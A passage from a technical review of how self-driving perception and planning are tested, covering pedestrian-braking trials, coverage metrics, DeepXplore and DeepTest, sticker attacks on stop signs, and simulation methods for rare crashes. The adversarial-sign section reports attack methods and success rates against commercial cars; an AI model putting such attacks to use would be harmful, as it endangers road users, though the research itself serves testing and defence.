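| Reflective jacket over black | None | 53% unlit, 58% at 10 lux, 62% at 20 lux |
| Reflective strips on black | None | None |

The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of all 167 runs, but no car's rate was close to that average. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%.

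Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the outline of the body, so the software registered separate pieces instead of a person. They did not establish the cause and left open whether strips would have the same effect on the bright fabric that road workers wear. The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested that kind of clothing later in 2025. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that the results at night ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the car. In daylight the clothing did not worsen performance, and the cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time, according to a summary by AAA (2025).

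These were ordinary cars with driver assistance. The three in the IIHS study relied on cameras, and two of them also had radar. The results do not carry over to a robotaxi with lidar, but they bear on how well a driver and an automatic system complement each other. Reflective strips make a person easier for a driver to see, so an attentive driver is a good safeguard when the system misses someone wearing them. A person in black on an unlit road is hard for both the driver and a camera to see, so the driver adds much less protection in that case.

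Overall crash statistics, like overall miss rates, can hide poor performance in particular conditions. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. IIHS introduced a separate night test in 2022, and more than half of the first 23 vehicles earned only a basic score or no credit, according to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022).

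In AAA's night tests, cars avoided the dummy in none of the runs in 2019 and in 60% of them in 2025. IIHS says carmakers were responding to its ratings, though the improvement could have other causes, such as better cameras. In Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025), Greg Brannon, who directs AAA's automotive research, says carmakers have become good at passing the standard tests but their systems do worse outside them.

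Kidd and Spivey have a similar worry about the standard dummy. It is meant to look like a person to every type of sensor, but it may encourage carmakers to build software that recognises the dummy and little else. Kidd and Spivey recommend testing with more outfits. Carmakers could learn to pass a fixed set of extra outfits too, so it would be better for testers to draw from a large wardrobe and not announce the choice.

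### Finding rare objects in recorded driving

Testers could stage the reflective strips because somebody had thought of them, but they have to search recordings for objects that nobody thought of. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, surveyed 100 practitioners and researchers and drew up a list of seven demands from the answers. Diversity of "corner cases", another name for edge cases, came first. The sample is not representative, since 59% of the respondents worked at research institutes and most of the 5,200 people emailed did not reply. Still, the demand is plausible, because a random sample of 10,000 images has only about a 10% chance of including an object that appears in one image out of 100,000.

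Developers therefore search their recordings for unusual moments, a practice called mining. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Stanford University and Nuro, a self-driving company.

1. Software searches the recordings for signs of an interesting event, such as sudden braking or a short distance to a collision, and cuts out a clip of about ten seconds.
2. A person watches the clip and marks which types of conflict it contains, using a list of 95 from a large study of human drivers. One example is a car that avoids an object in the road and hits another vehicle.
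3. The developers use these labels to train a vision-language model, which then labels many more clips.
4. A smaller and cheaper model learns to predict the same labels from data that the car's perception system has already computed.

This makes it practical to count how often each type of conflict occurs in a large collection and find which types are missing. But the method can overlook the failures that matter most. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian won't brake for her, so the first step may never select the clip. The fourth step has a similar weakness, because the small model can only use what the perception system has represented. Yildiz and colleagues also acknowledge that the small model can reproduce errors in the larger model's labels.

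Comparing two sensors avoids part of this problem. CODA, a set of rare objects published in 2022, was built from clusters of lidar points that did not match anything a camera detector had recognised, which people then checked and labelled. Its 1,500 scenes contain an average of four unusual objects each, such as dogs and pushchairs. Detectors trained on ordinary driving data scored no more than 12.8% on average recall, a measure of how many objects a detector finds and how accurately it outlines them. Low scores are unsurprising, because a detector trained on a fixed list of classes learns to treat everything else as background. The scores are four years old and are weak evidence about current detectors.

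Waymo's end-to-end driving set, released in 2025, has 4,021 clips of situations that arise in less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. It scores the path the software chooses instead of the boxes it draws around objects. Human raters scored several possible paths for each clip out of 10, and the software's score depends on how closely its path matches the paths they rated. The winning entry in Waymo's 2025 contest averaged 7.99. Scoring the path comes closer to measuring what matters on the road, because a car can respond safely to an object it cannot identify. However, software can also score well by staying in its lane without detecting the object beside it, and a good average can hide a few dangerous paths.

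Testers can also create images by computer, either from scratch or by altering real ones. Li and colleagues decided against this because adding a fog filter to a photograph doesn't reproduce what fog does to a real scene. But their real images contained almost no fog or snow, so they could not test detectors in either condition.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Yildiz and colleagues define coverage as how fully a data set includes the conditions, behaviours and hazards of the operational design domain. For conditions such as weather and lighting, testers can measure coverage exactly by listing the values of each condition and counting the combinations they have tested.

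The number of combinations of test conditions grows quickly. If a tester varies six conditions (lighting, weather, clothing, body position, height, and how much of the person is hidden) and gives each one five values, there are 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. At ten minutes a run, trying each combination once on a track would take 108 days of continuous testing.

A common compromise is to cover every pair of values. Two conditions with five values each have 25 combinations, and a single test can include only one of them, so at least 25 tests are necessary. For six conditions, 25 are also enough. The tester numbers the values of each condition from 0 to 4, takes each of the 25 possible pairs of numbers *a* and *b*, and sets the six conditions to

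*a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*, *a* + 3*b*, *a* + 4*b*,

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 5. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, the values are 2, 3, 0, 3, 1 and 4. Because 5 is a prime number, the values of any two conditions are enough to work out *a* and *b*. No two tests can therefore have the same values for the same two conditions, so the 25 tests include all 25 combinations of every pair. They would take about four hours.

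Some failures need three conditions at once, such as a short person with hidden legs in low light. Any three conditions have 125 possible combinations of values, so covering every triple takes at least 125 tests. The 25 tests above include only 25 of those combinations, so they have a one-in-five chance of including the particular one that causes a failure.

The Honda in the IIHS study shows why testing one condition at a time is not enough. With low beams, it braked only when the road had street lighting and the dummy wore plain clothes. A tester who changed only the clothes on an unlit road, or only the lighting with the dummy in the reflective jacket, would have concluded that the change made no difference. Kidd and Spivey found the pattern because they tried all 24 combinations, although 12 well-chosen ones would have covered every pair of conditions.

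Testing a combination of conditions once may not reveal a failure. If a car fails in one run out of four under that combination, a single run has a 75% chance of missing the fault, and three runs still have a 42% chance. The method also treats all combinations as equally important, so testers need to add runs for those that are common on real roads or especially dangerous.

### Small slices, unnamed slices and missed boxes

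Dividing a test set into slices leaves fewer people in each. In the revised study, all eight detectors were significantly worse on children in dry weather, but in rain three of the four specialised pedestrian detectors no longer showed a significant difference. The average gap was almost the same, at 21.3 points in dry weather and 21.6 in rain. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may slightly reduce the bias, but a simpler explanation is that the rainy images contained too few children. The published percentages imply only about 20. If a detector misses 10 out of 20, its true miss rate could be roughly 30% to 70%, so even a large gap can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

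Even a perfect score on such a slice would prove little. By the zero-failure rule used for fatal crashes, a detector that finds all 20 children could still miss up to about 14% of such children. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, a tester would need about 300 children in the rain and no misses. The children would have to come from different scenes, because pictures of the same child are not independent tests.

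Testers also have to name a slice before they can score it. The 95 conflict types in the *SCOUT* study mainly describe how road users' paths meet, so a collection could include all of them and still have nobody wearing reflective strips. Testers can partly get around this by looking for what the people a detector missed have in common. This may reveal an unnamed slice, but only if the test set contains such people and labels them correctly.

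Missing a pedestrian in one image also doesn't mean that a car would hit that person. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) presented the findings as if they applied to driverless cars, although the eight detectors were research models that worked from single camera images. Waymo's cars take many readings a second and also have lidar and radar. A car that failed to notice a quarter of all adults would hit people often, but Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

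Developers should check how the complete system handles the people this research identifies, because a small body or hidden legs can make a detector miss the same person in one image after another. For each child on a test track or in a recording, a developer could compare the car's distance from her when it began to track her steadily with the distance it needed to stop. The share of children whom the car tracked too late would measure danger better than the share of labeled boxes it missed.

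## Generated and adversarial test images: DeepXplore, DeepTest and altered stop signs

Labelling street images for a test set takes a lot of human work. A computer can make millions of new test images, for instance by darkening photographs or adding fog, but somebody would still have to label each one. In 2017 two groups of researchers published ways to avoid this labelling when testing networks that steer a car. DeepXplore looks for images on which similar networks give different outputs, and DeepTest checks whether a network steers differently after a change to the image that should not matter. Other researchers have altered real stop signs to find out whether a car would misread them.

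### Networks that disagree

Suppose three separately trained networks receive the same picture of a left-hand bend. If two steer left and one steers right, we know at least one is wrong without anyone having to label the picture. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) searches for such disagreements, starting with a picture on which all the networks agree.

1. The program picks one network at random to be the dissenter.
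2. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter every network's output.
3. It changes the picture slightly, in the direction that pushes the dissenter away from the shared answer and keeps the others on it.
4. It repeats the calculation and the change until the networks disagree.

The user restricts the changes to realistic ones. In the main driving tests, the program could only make the whole picture lighter or darker.

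Such a search could easily find the same weakness again and again. Pei and colleagues therefore gave it another goal, which was to raise neuron coverage. A neuron is one of the small units of calculation in a network. It outputs a number for each picture, and it counts as activated if that number exceeds a threshold *t*. For a set of test pictures *T* and a network with neurons *N*, neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test activates:

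*NC*(*T*) = |{*n* in *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*}| / |*N*|.

Under the formula printed in *DeepXplore*, a neuron counts as covered only if every test activates it. In the paper's experiments, and in the definition in *RobOT* (2021), activation by any one test is enough.

Pei and colleagues illustrate the measure with a network of eight neurons that sorts pictures into cars and faces. A picture of a red car activates five of them, so the coverage is 62.5%. If a picture of a face then activated two of the other three, coverage would rise to 87.5%.

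For networks that sort pictures into classes, the search tries to make this sum as large as possible:

DeepXplore alters an image to make one network disagree with the others by maximizing (sum of the other networks' confidence in the shared answer) − λ₁ × (that network's confidence in it) + λ₂ × (the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much effort goes into making the dissenter change its answer and how much into coverage.

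The researchers tried DeepXplore on 15 networks, whose tasks included reading handwritten digits and spotting malicious software. Three were steering networks based on a design by the chip maker Nvidia and trained on recordings from Udacity, an online school that had run a self-driving contest. Starting from 2,000 pictures for each steering network, the program found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 altered pictures that made the networks disagree. In one case, a network correctly steered left on the original picture but turned right, toward a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

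The method reports only disagreements between networks, so it cannot find an error they all share, such as missing the same child. Pei and colleagues think such errors are rare because developers usually build and train their networks independently, but that seems too optimistic. Their own three steering networks had similar designs and were trained on the same pictures, and in the King's College London study all eight pedestrian detectors did worse on children than on adults.

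### Rain that should not change the steering

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) needs only one network. It relies on metamorphic testing, in which the tester checks whether the answers to two related questions are consistent, without knowing the right answer to either. For example, a tester who does not know the shortest route between two towns can still check that opening a new road never lengthens the route a planner returns. *DeepTest* applies this idea to steering. Light rain does not change the shape of a bend, so it should hardly change the steering angle.

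They altered pictures in nine ways, including blur, small rotations, and rain and fog made with Photoshop filters. Requiring exactly the same angle would have raised too many false alarms, since a car can safely steer a little more or less. The program therefore accepts an altered picture if

(*a* − *s*)² ≤ λ × *E*,

where *a* is the network's angle for the altered picture, *s* is the angle at which a human driver steered in the original recording, and *E* is the network's mean squared error on unaltered pictures. The human angle serves as a label, but it comes free with the recording. With a tolerance λ of 5, the program reports an error when the network is off by more than √5, or about 2.2, times its typical error. A network that is typically 2 degrees off would have to be more than 4.5 degrees off.

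Tian and colleagues tested three networks that had finished second (Rambo), third (Chauffeur) and sixth (Epoch) in Udacity's contest. With the tolerance parameter λ set to 5, they counted 6,339 errors.

| Change to the picture | Rambo | Chauffeur | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, brightness, contrast or a small shift in geometry | 49 | 152 | 129 |
| Rain | 27 | 650 | 64 |
| Fog | 4,112 | 201 | 135 |
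| Combinations chosen to raise neuron coverage | 666 | 89 | 65 |
| Total | 4,854 | 1,092 | 393 |

The researchers looked through the errors and judged 130 of them to be false alarms, though they admit that such judgements are subjective. The network did steer badly on the other 6,209 pictures, but the total is a poor measure of how many faults the networks have. Rambo's 4,112 errors in fog make up 65% of all the errors found and may all come from a single weakness.

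The totals also depend on the tolerance. Raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts rain errors from 6,133 to 63. The tolerance is a multiple of each network's own error, so a less accurate network gets a larger one. Of the three networks, Rambo was the most accurate on ordinary pictures and had the most reported errors. Epoch was the least accurate and had the fewest, so the table doesn't show that Epoch is the safest.

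Metamorphic testing can also miss errors that a model makes on both the original and the altered image. For example, a tester could require a pedestrian detector to find everyone in a rainy version of a picture whom it found in the dry original. If the detector missed a child in both, the test would not reveal the error. Comparing the output with a human's, as Tian and colleagues did with the steering angle, avoids this problem, but for pedestrians it requires people to label the original pictures.

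Rain added in Photoshop changes the picture after the camera has taken it, so it leaves out drops on the lens and cannot show how lidar or radar would respond. The three networks had no lidar or radar and could not brake, so their errors do not show how a complete car would behave.

### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Both groups used neuron coverage to guide their searches. The measure is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. Code coverage is useless for a network because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every picture. Pei and colleagues found that testing their steering networks on ten random pictures ran all the code but activated less than 4% of the neurons.

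Neuron coverage is less like code coverage than it seems. A test cannot reveal a fault in a line of code that it never runs, so low code coverage is a clear warning. But while a line either runs or doesn't, a neuron can be active to any degree, so neuron coverage depends on the threshold the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the same test images covered 78% of a steering network's neurons at a threshold of 0, 13% at 0.2 and less than 1% at 0.75.

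Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which neurons activate together. Pei and colleagues justify the metric with the example of a clown picture, which might activate a "red" neuron and a "nose" neuron together and lead the network to classify it as a car. But a red car and an ordinary face would cover both neurons separately, so a test set could reach full coverage without a clown. Testers can require every pair of weather and lighting conditions, but requiring every pair of neurons is impractical. The steering network in Harel-Canada's study has 82,669 neurons and therefore about 3.4 billion pairs.

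Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher coverage goes with more failures. They took two standard programs that alter pictures to make a network fail, and added a reward for activating more neurons. By varying the strength of this reward and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each for eight networks, two of which steer cars. They calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of pictures on which the network failed, one for each combination of network, program and threshold, using four thresholds. Two of the 64 correlations were both strong and positive, and 33 were negative. For the two steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural pictures.

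The reward probably competes with the search for failures. On average, the altered pictures made the networks fail 65% of the time without the reward and 35% of the time with it at its strongest setting. Pei and colleagues had seen a smaller effect with handwritten digits, where the coverage goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%.

They considered this an acceptable trade-off because the pictures became more varied, and a hundred different failures are more useful than a thousand copies of one. The argument is sound, and a correlation with the number of failures does not refute it. But they measured variety by how much the pixels differed from the original picture, and a large difference need not mean that the failures had different causes. Harel-Canada and colleagues instead measured variety by checking whether the tests produced an even mix of answers from the network, and found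 a strong positive correlation with coverage in only 3 of 64 cases. They warn against making coverage the goal of a search, though they do not call it useless.

Other studies reach similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found by the accompanying search for failures. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues retrained networks on tests generated by a coverage-driven program. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the networks did not improve as coverage rose, and a plain search for failures worked better than the coverage-driven one.

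### What testers measure instead

No single measure had replaced neuron coverage by 2026, but some researchers had refined it. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) lists versions that divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the tests reach, and others that follow paths through the network. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, focus on the neurons that matter most to the network's decisions. Researchers still debate these refinements. At a software engineering conference in April 2026, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues presented *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, a critical review of a version that works layer by layer.

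Other researchers test the network without examining its internals. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and Bagherzadeh (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, propose measuring how varied the test images are. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that measures based on a network's structure are burdensome when developers keep retraining it. They would still combine these with black-box measures.

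A company can improve its test set more easily if it measures what the pictures show rather than which neurons they activate. An engineer who learns that the set contains no children in the rain knows what to photograph next, which would be unclear from learning only that no test activates neuron 41,207.

### Stickers on stop signs

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a network gets it wrong. The first well-known ones were digital pictures with changes too small for people to see. Physical ones are harder to make because the alteration has to work when a camera records it from many distances and angles and in changing light.

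In a study published in 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues tested whether an attacker could make a network misread a real road sign. They put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that the network would read it as a 45 mph speed limit. It did so in all of their laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. People would still recognise the stop sign and might take the stickers for graffiti.

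Jiajun Lu and colleagues had already replied to an early version of the study in 2017. Eykholt's network was a classifier, which only has to name the sign in a picture. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the altered signs, and both still found stop signs. In a related experiment with other altered signs, a detector recognised the signs in most of the pictures taken from different distances and angles. The researchers concluded that an approaching car might misread such a sign at a few distances but would read it correctly at most.

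Their reply was right about the altered signs that existed then, but researchers later designed alterations to fool detectors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists three such methods whose inventors reported success rates of 60.5% to 98.8% against the detector they targeted. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed consistent success against one commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

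### Altered signs and commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tried the three methods on four popular cars of model year 2023 or 2024. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits (one recognises both), which gives five pairs of car and sign. An attacker normally cannot see inside a carmaker's software, so the researchers designed each altered sign for a public detector and checked whether it also worked on the car. They used two public detectors for each method, which made 30 combinations, and drove each combination three times.

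Only 2 of the 30 combinations hid the sign from the car. Both involved the stop sign and the same car, and worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the methods' original tests on detectors other than the intended one.

The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park in bright sunshine. Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works only sometimes. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the American cars with sign recognition sold in 2023. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

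The researchers judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display and did not test whether the car would brake. The driver of such a car can see the stop sign despite the stickers and remains responsible for stopping. A robotaxi has no driver to notice the sign, but if it carries a detailed map, the sign may be marked on it. A map would not help with a temporary sign, such as one held by a road worker.

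Wang and colleagues found a possible reason why the attacks did so badly. They showed each car a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, discarded Herzberg's past positions each time it changed her class.

A sign is much harder to hide from a car that remembers earlier detections. Suppose a car has 20 chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an alteration has an independent 90% probability of hiding the sign each time. A car without memory would miss the sign most of the time, but a car with memory would miss it only if the alteration worked all 20 times, which has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. Wang and colleagues found that some published attacks with success rates of 50% to 90% worked no more than 6.6% of the time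 by this stricter standard.

The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous. If a car reads a picture on a billboard 20 times, with a 10% chance of mistaking it for a stop sign each time, the probability that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and the car then remembers the sign. Successive readings are not independent, so the true figures would be less extreme, but memory would still make the car less likely to miss a real sign and more likely to accept a false one.

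Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed, because the one car without it was never fooled and the car that was fooled twice had it. Differences between the carmakers' detectors and the public ones probably matter too.

### From a found failure to a risk on the road

A test set built by searching for failures shows that they exist but not how often they occur on the road, because the search selects images for their effect on the network rather than for how common they are. A developer also needs that frequency to estimate the risk.

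In a hypothetical example, a network misreads a certain altered sign 90% of the time, and a car meets such a sign once every 100 million miles. The same network misses a stop sign in low sun 1% of the time, and a car approaches one in low sun every 100 miles. Over 100 million miles, the altered sign causes about one failure and low sun causes 10,000, although the altered sign would look far worse in a test report of failure rates.

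This calculation works for fog and sun, but less well for sabotage. Nobody can estimate from past traffic how many signs people will alter next year, and an attack that works on one car should work on every car with the same software. A developer therefore has reason to fix such a weakness even if no car has yet encountered it on the road. Still, the danger should not be exaggerated, since anyone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can already steal it.

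In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues warn that many test methods put a car in situations it could not possibly handle and then unfairly reject it. They are writing about manoeuvres in traffic, but the same problem arises with test images when the fog is so thick that no one could steer by them. They also found that most of the eight open autopilots they tested could pass a hard test and then fail an easier one. If that holds for perception too, a network that copes with heavy fog may still fail in light fog, so testers have to try both.

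### Retraining on the failures

The obvious use for a picture that a network gets wrong is to add it to the training data, with the right answer, and train the network again. Tian and colleagues did this with Epoch, the network that had finished sixth. They added two-thirds of their rain and fog pictures to its training data and tested the retrained network on the remaining third.

| Test pictures | Mean squared error before | After retraining | Reduction |
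|---|---|---|---|
| Rain added | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |
| Fog added | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |

Retraining nearly halved the errors in rain and fog without increasing them in clear weather. But the researchers divided the pictures at random, and all of them came from one recorded drive, so many test pictures must have been almost identical to training pictures. The rain and fog in both sets also came from the same Photoshop filters, so the improvement may be limited to those filters and that stretch of road.

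Pei and colleagues tested retraining only on networks that read handwritten digits. Adding 100 of DeepXplore's pictures to 60,000 ordinary ones raised accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding 100 random or adversarial pictures did. They labelled each DeepXplore picture with the networks' majority answer, which avoids labelling by hand but trains the network on a wrong label whenever the majority is wrong.

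Retraining against one kind of failure may also leave others in place. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* reports that retraining on failures from a plain search did not fix those found by coverage-driven programs. Someone who alters signs can also search the retrained network for new failures. Fog and other weather do not adapt to retraining, so retraining is more likely to fix weather problems than to stop an attacker.

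To find out whether a repair works, a developer should test the new network on roads that were not in the training data and in real fog, or at least in fog generated by a different program. The developer should also repeat the tests the old network passed, because a change can break something that used to work, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses.

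## Speeding up the search for rare crashes in simulation

An altered photograph tests a network's response at a single moment, but a crash develops over several seconds and depends on what other road users do. Developers therefore run the driving software through whole drives in a simulator, where simulated cars and pedestrians react to it. A fleet needs to drive hundreds of millions of miles on real roads to show how often it kills people, and simulated miles are far cheaper. But crashes are so rare that almost all the computing is wasted if the simulator only copies ordinary traffic. Researchers have found ways to make dangerous moments more frequent, though most of their methods test how the car reacts to objects and not whether it detects them.

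### Why copying ordinary traffic is wasteful

Suppose a car crashes in one simulated drive out of a million. If engineers expect *k* crashes in a set of drives, chance typically moves the actual number up or down by about √*k*. To estimate the crash rate to within 10%, they need about 100 crashes, because √100 is 10, which is 10% of 100. That takes about 100 million drives, nearly all of them uneventful, and the estimate would still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. To be 95% sure that the estimate is within 10%, they would need about 384 million drives.

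Importance sampling achieves the same precision with far fewer drives. Engineers make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator than on the road, then correct for this by giving each crash a weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over all simulated crashes.

Here *n* is the number of drives and *x* is what the other road users did in a drive that ended in a crash. *P*(*x*) is the probability of that behaviour in real traffic, and *Q*(*x*) is its probability in the simulator.

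Suppose another vehicle cuts in sharply in one drive out of 10,000, and the test car crashes in 1% of those drives and in no others. The engineers change the simulator so that half of all drives include a sharp cut-in.

| | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with a sharp cut-in | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Drives that end in a crash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Drives needed for 100 crashes | 100 million | 20,000 |
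| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 100/100 million = 1 in a million | (100 × 0.0002)/20,000 = 1 in a million |

The altered traffic gives the same answer with 5,000 times fewer drives, but only because the engineers knew where the danger was. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million drives for a reason unrelated to cut-ins, so its true crash rate is two in a million. About 10,000 of the altered drives have no cut-in, and the chance that any of them ends in one of these other crashes is only 1%. In 99 studies out of 100, the engineers would report a rate of about one in a million, half the true rate, and have 100 crashes to support it. In the remaining study, a single crash with a weight of about 2 would raise the estimate to about 101 in a million. The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true rate over many studies,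 but a developer usually runs only one.

The estimate also depends on how well the engineers know *P*. If drivers cut in twice as often as the traffic model assumes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and simulating more drives won't correct the estimate.

### Training the traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic offers many more possibilities than a single cut-in. In a detailed simulator, every nearby vehicle chooses a manoeuvre every tenth of a second, and the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios *P*/*Q* for all these choices. If one drive's ratio is 20% larger than another's at each of 100 choices, its weight is about 80 million times as large. A few crashes with enormous weights can then dominate the estimate.

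In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) limited this problem by altering very few choices. They built a traffic model from recordings of human drivers in Michigan. In their simulator, the vehicles around the test car follow this model, except the one that poses the greatest danger to the test car at that moment. A neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in.

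Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that score well. Each crash lowered the score, and crashes with large weights lowered it most because they make the estimate less reliable. A network that controlled the traffic during its own training could therefore improve its score by avoiding crashes that were hard to account for, and when this setup was tried, the estimated crash rate was too low. They instead collected the training data from traffic with a fixed 1% chance of a dangerous manoeuvre at critical moments.

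Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost every drive ends without a crash and teaches the network nothing. The researchers therefore discarded the moments when no manoeuvre by another vehicle could noticeably change the chance of a crash, and trained the network only on the rest, an approach they called "dense" learning. To show its effect, they gave a network control of the eight nearest vehicles and rewarded it for every crash. The method discarded 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, in one case by surrounding the car with three vehicles, whereas a network trained on all the data made no progress.

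The table shows how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence. Reaching that precision in ordinary traffic requires about 30 crashes.

| Setting | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
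| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the method reduced the simulated driving needed from about 47 million miles to 23,000. That saving doesn't count the computing used to train the network on 500 processor cores, but developers can reuse the trained traffic. The same traffic also worked on a second driving model without retraining, and was again about a thousand times faster than ordinary traffic.

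The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on two test tracks in Michigan. The vehicles around it were simulated as it drove. The 25 million laps of ordinary traffic are a calculated figure; nobody drove them. With the detailed traffic model, the car would still have needed around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so Feng and colleagues switched to a simpler model for the track tests. The hundred-thousandfold speed-up therefore applies to simplified traffic, and a thousandfold is the better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

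Feng and colleagues also checked their estimates by running 234 million drives in ordinary traffic, and the weighted results from the trained traffic agreed. At the crash rate they report, that many drives would produce only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed an error of up to about a quarter in the overall rate, and larger errors in the rates for particular types of crash.

The speed-up also depends on the formula that identifies critical moments from the vehicles' positions and speeds. A car that sometimes swerves for no reason on an empty road would crash at moments the formula classifies as harmless. The trained traffic would not make those crashes more frequent, so the tests could easily miss them, like the crashes unrelated to cut-ins in the example above.

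### Looking for the likeliest crash

A developer who wants to repair the software may care less about the crash rate than about how the next crash is likely to happen. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. It looks for the most probable failure because finding just any failure is too easy. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve across the line too late for any driver to avoid it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), researchers from NASA and other institutions applied the method to prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

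Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. A search program controls how the pedestrians accelerate and how far the car's measurements of their position and speed are off. At each step it receives a penalty of

log(1 + *M*),

where *M* measures how unusual its choice is. A pedestrian who keeps walking steadily costs nothing, and one who suddenly sprints costs a lot. A drive that ends without a collision costs at least 10,000, plus an amount that grows with the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The program therefore learns to cause a collision with the least unusual behaviour possible.

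The search found several collisions. The researchers had given the car a simple driving model that ignores people until they step into the road, so it could react too late to someone who stepped off the kerb quickly. They say that this model is unsafe and that they wanted to test the search. The result is evidence that the search can find a known weakness, but not that it would find an unknown one in a commercial car.

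The most likely crash is not enough to calculate a crash rate. Suppose one sequence of events has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash, and 10,000 other sequences each have a one-in-10-billion chance. The most likely sequence accounts for only about 0.1% of the risk, so preventing it alone would hardly make the car safer. The method is more useful when one repair prevents many related crashes, as it would for the car that ignores people on the kerb.

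Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the search also tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and that it keeps finding the same types. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures. Developers need some such correction because unavoidable crashes give them nothing to repair.

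Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs an old and a new system in parallel and searches for the most likely events in which only the new one fails. This would suit a company that updates its software every few weeks. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, made cars drive past stopped school buses. Such a comparison could reveal that fault, but only if the simulator contained school buses and the engineers had counted illegal passes, not just collisions, as failures.

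Starting the search from near misses takes less computation. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a program that works in four steps.

1. It takes a simulated drive that ended safely.
2. It finds the moments at which another road user came closest to crossing the car's path.
3. It cuts out a short clip around each of these moments.
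4. It reruns the clip with a small change, such as a faster vehicle or a different steering angle.

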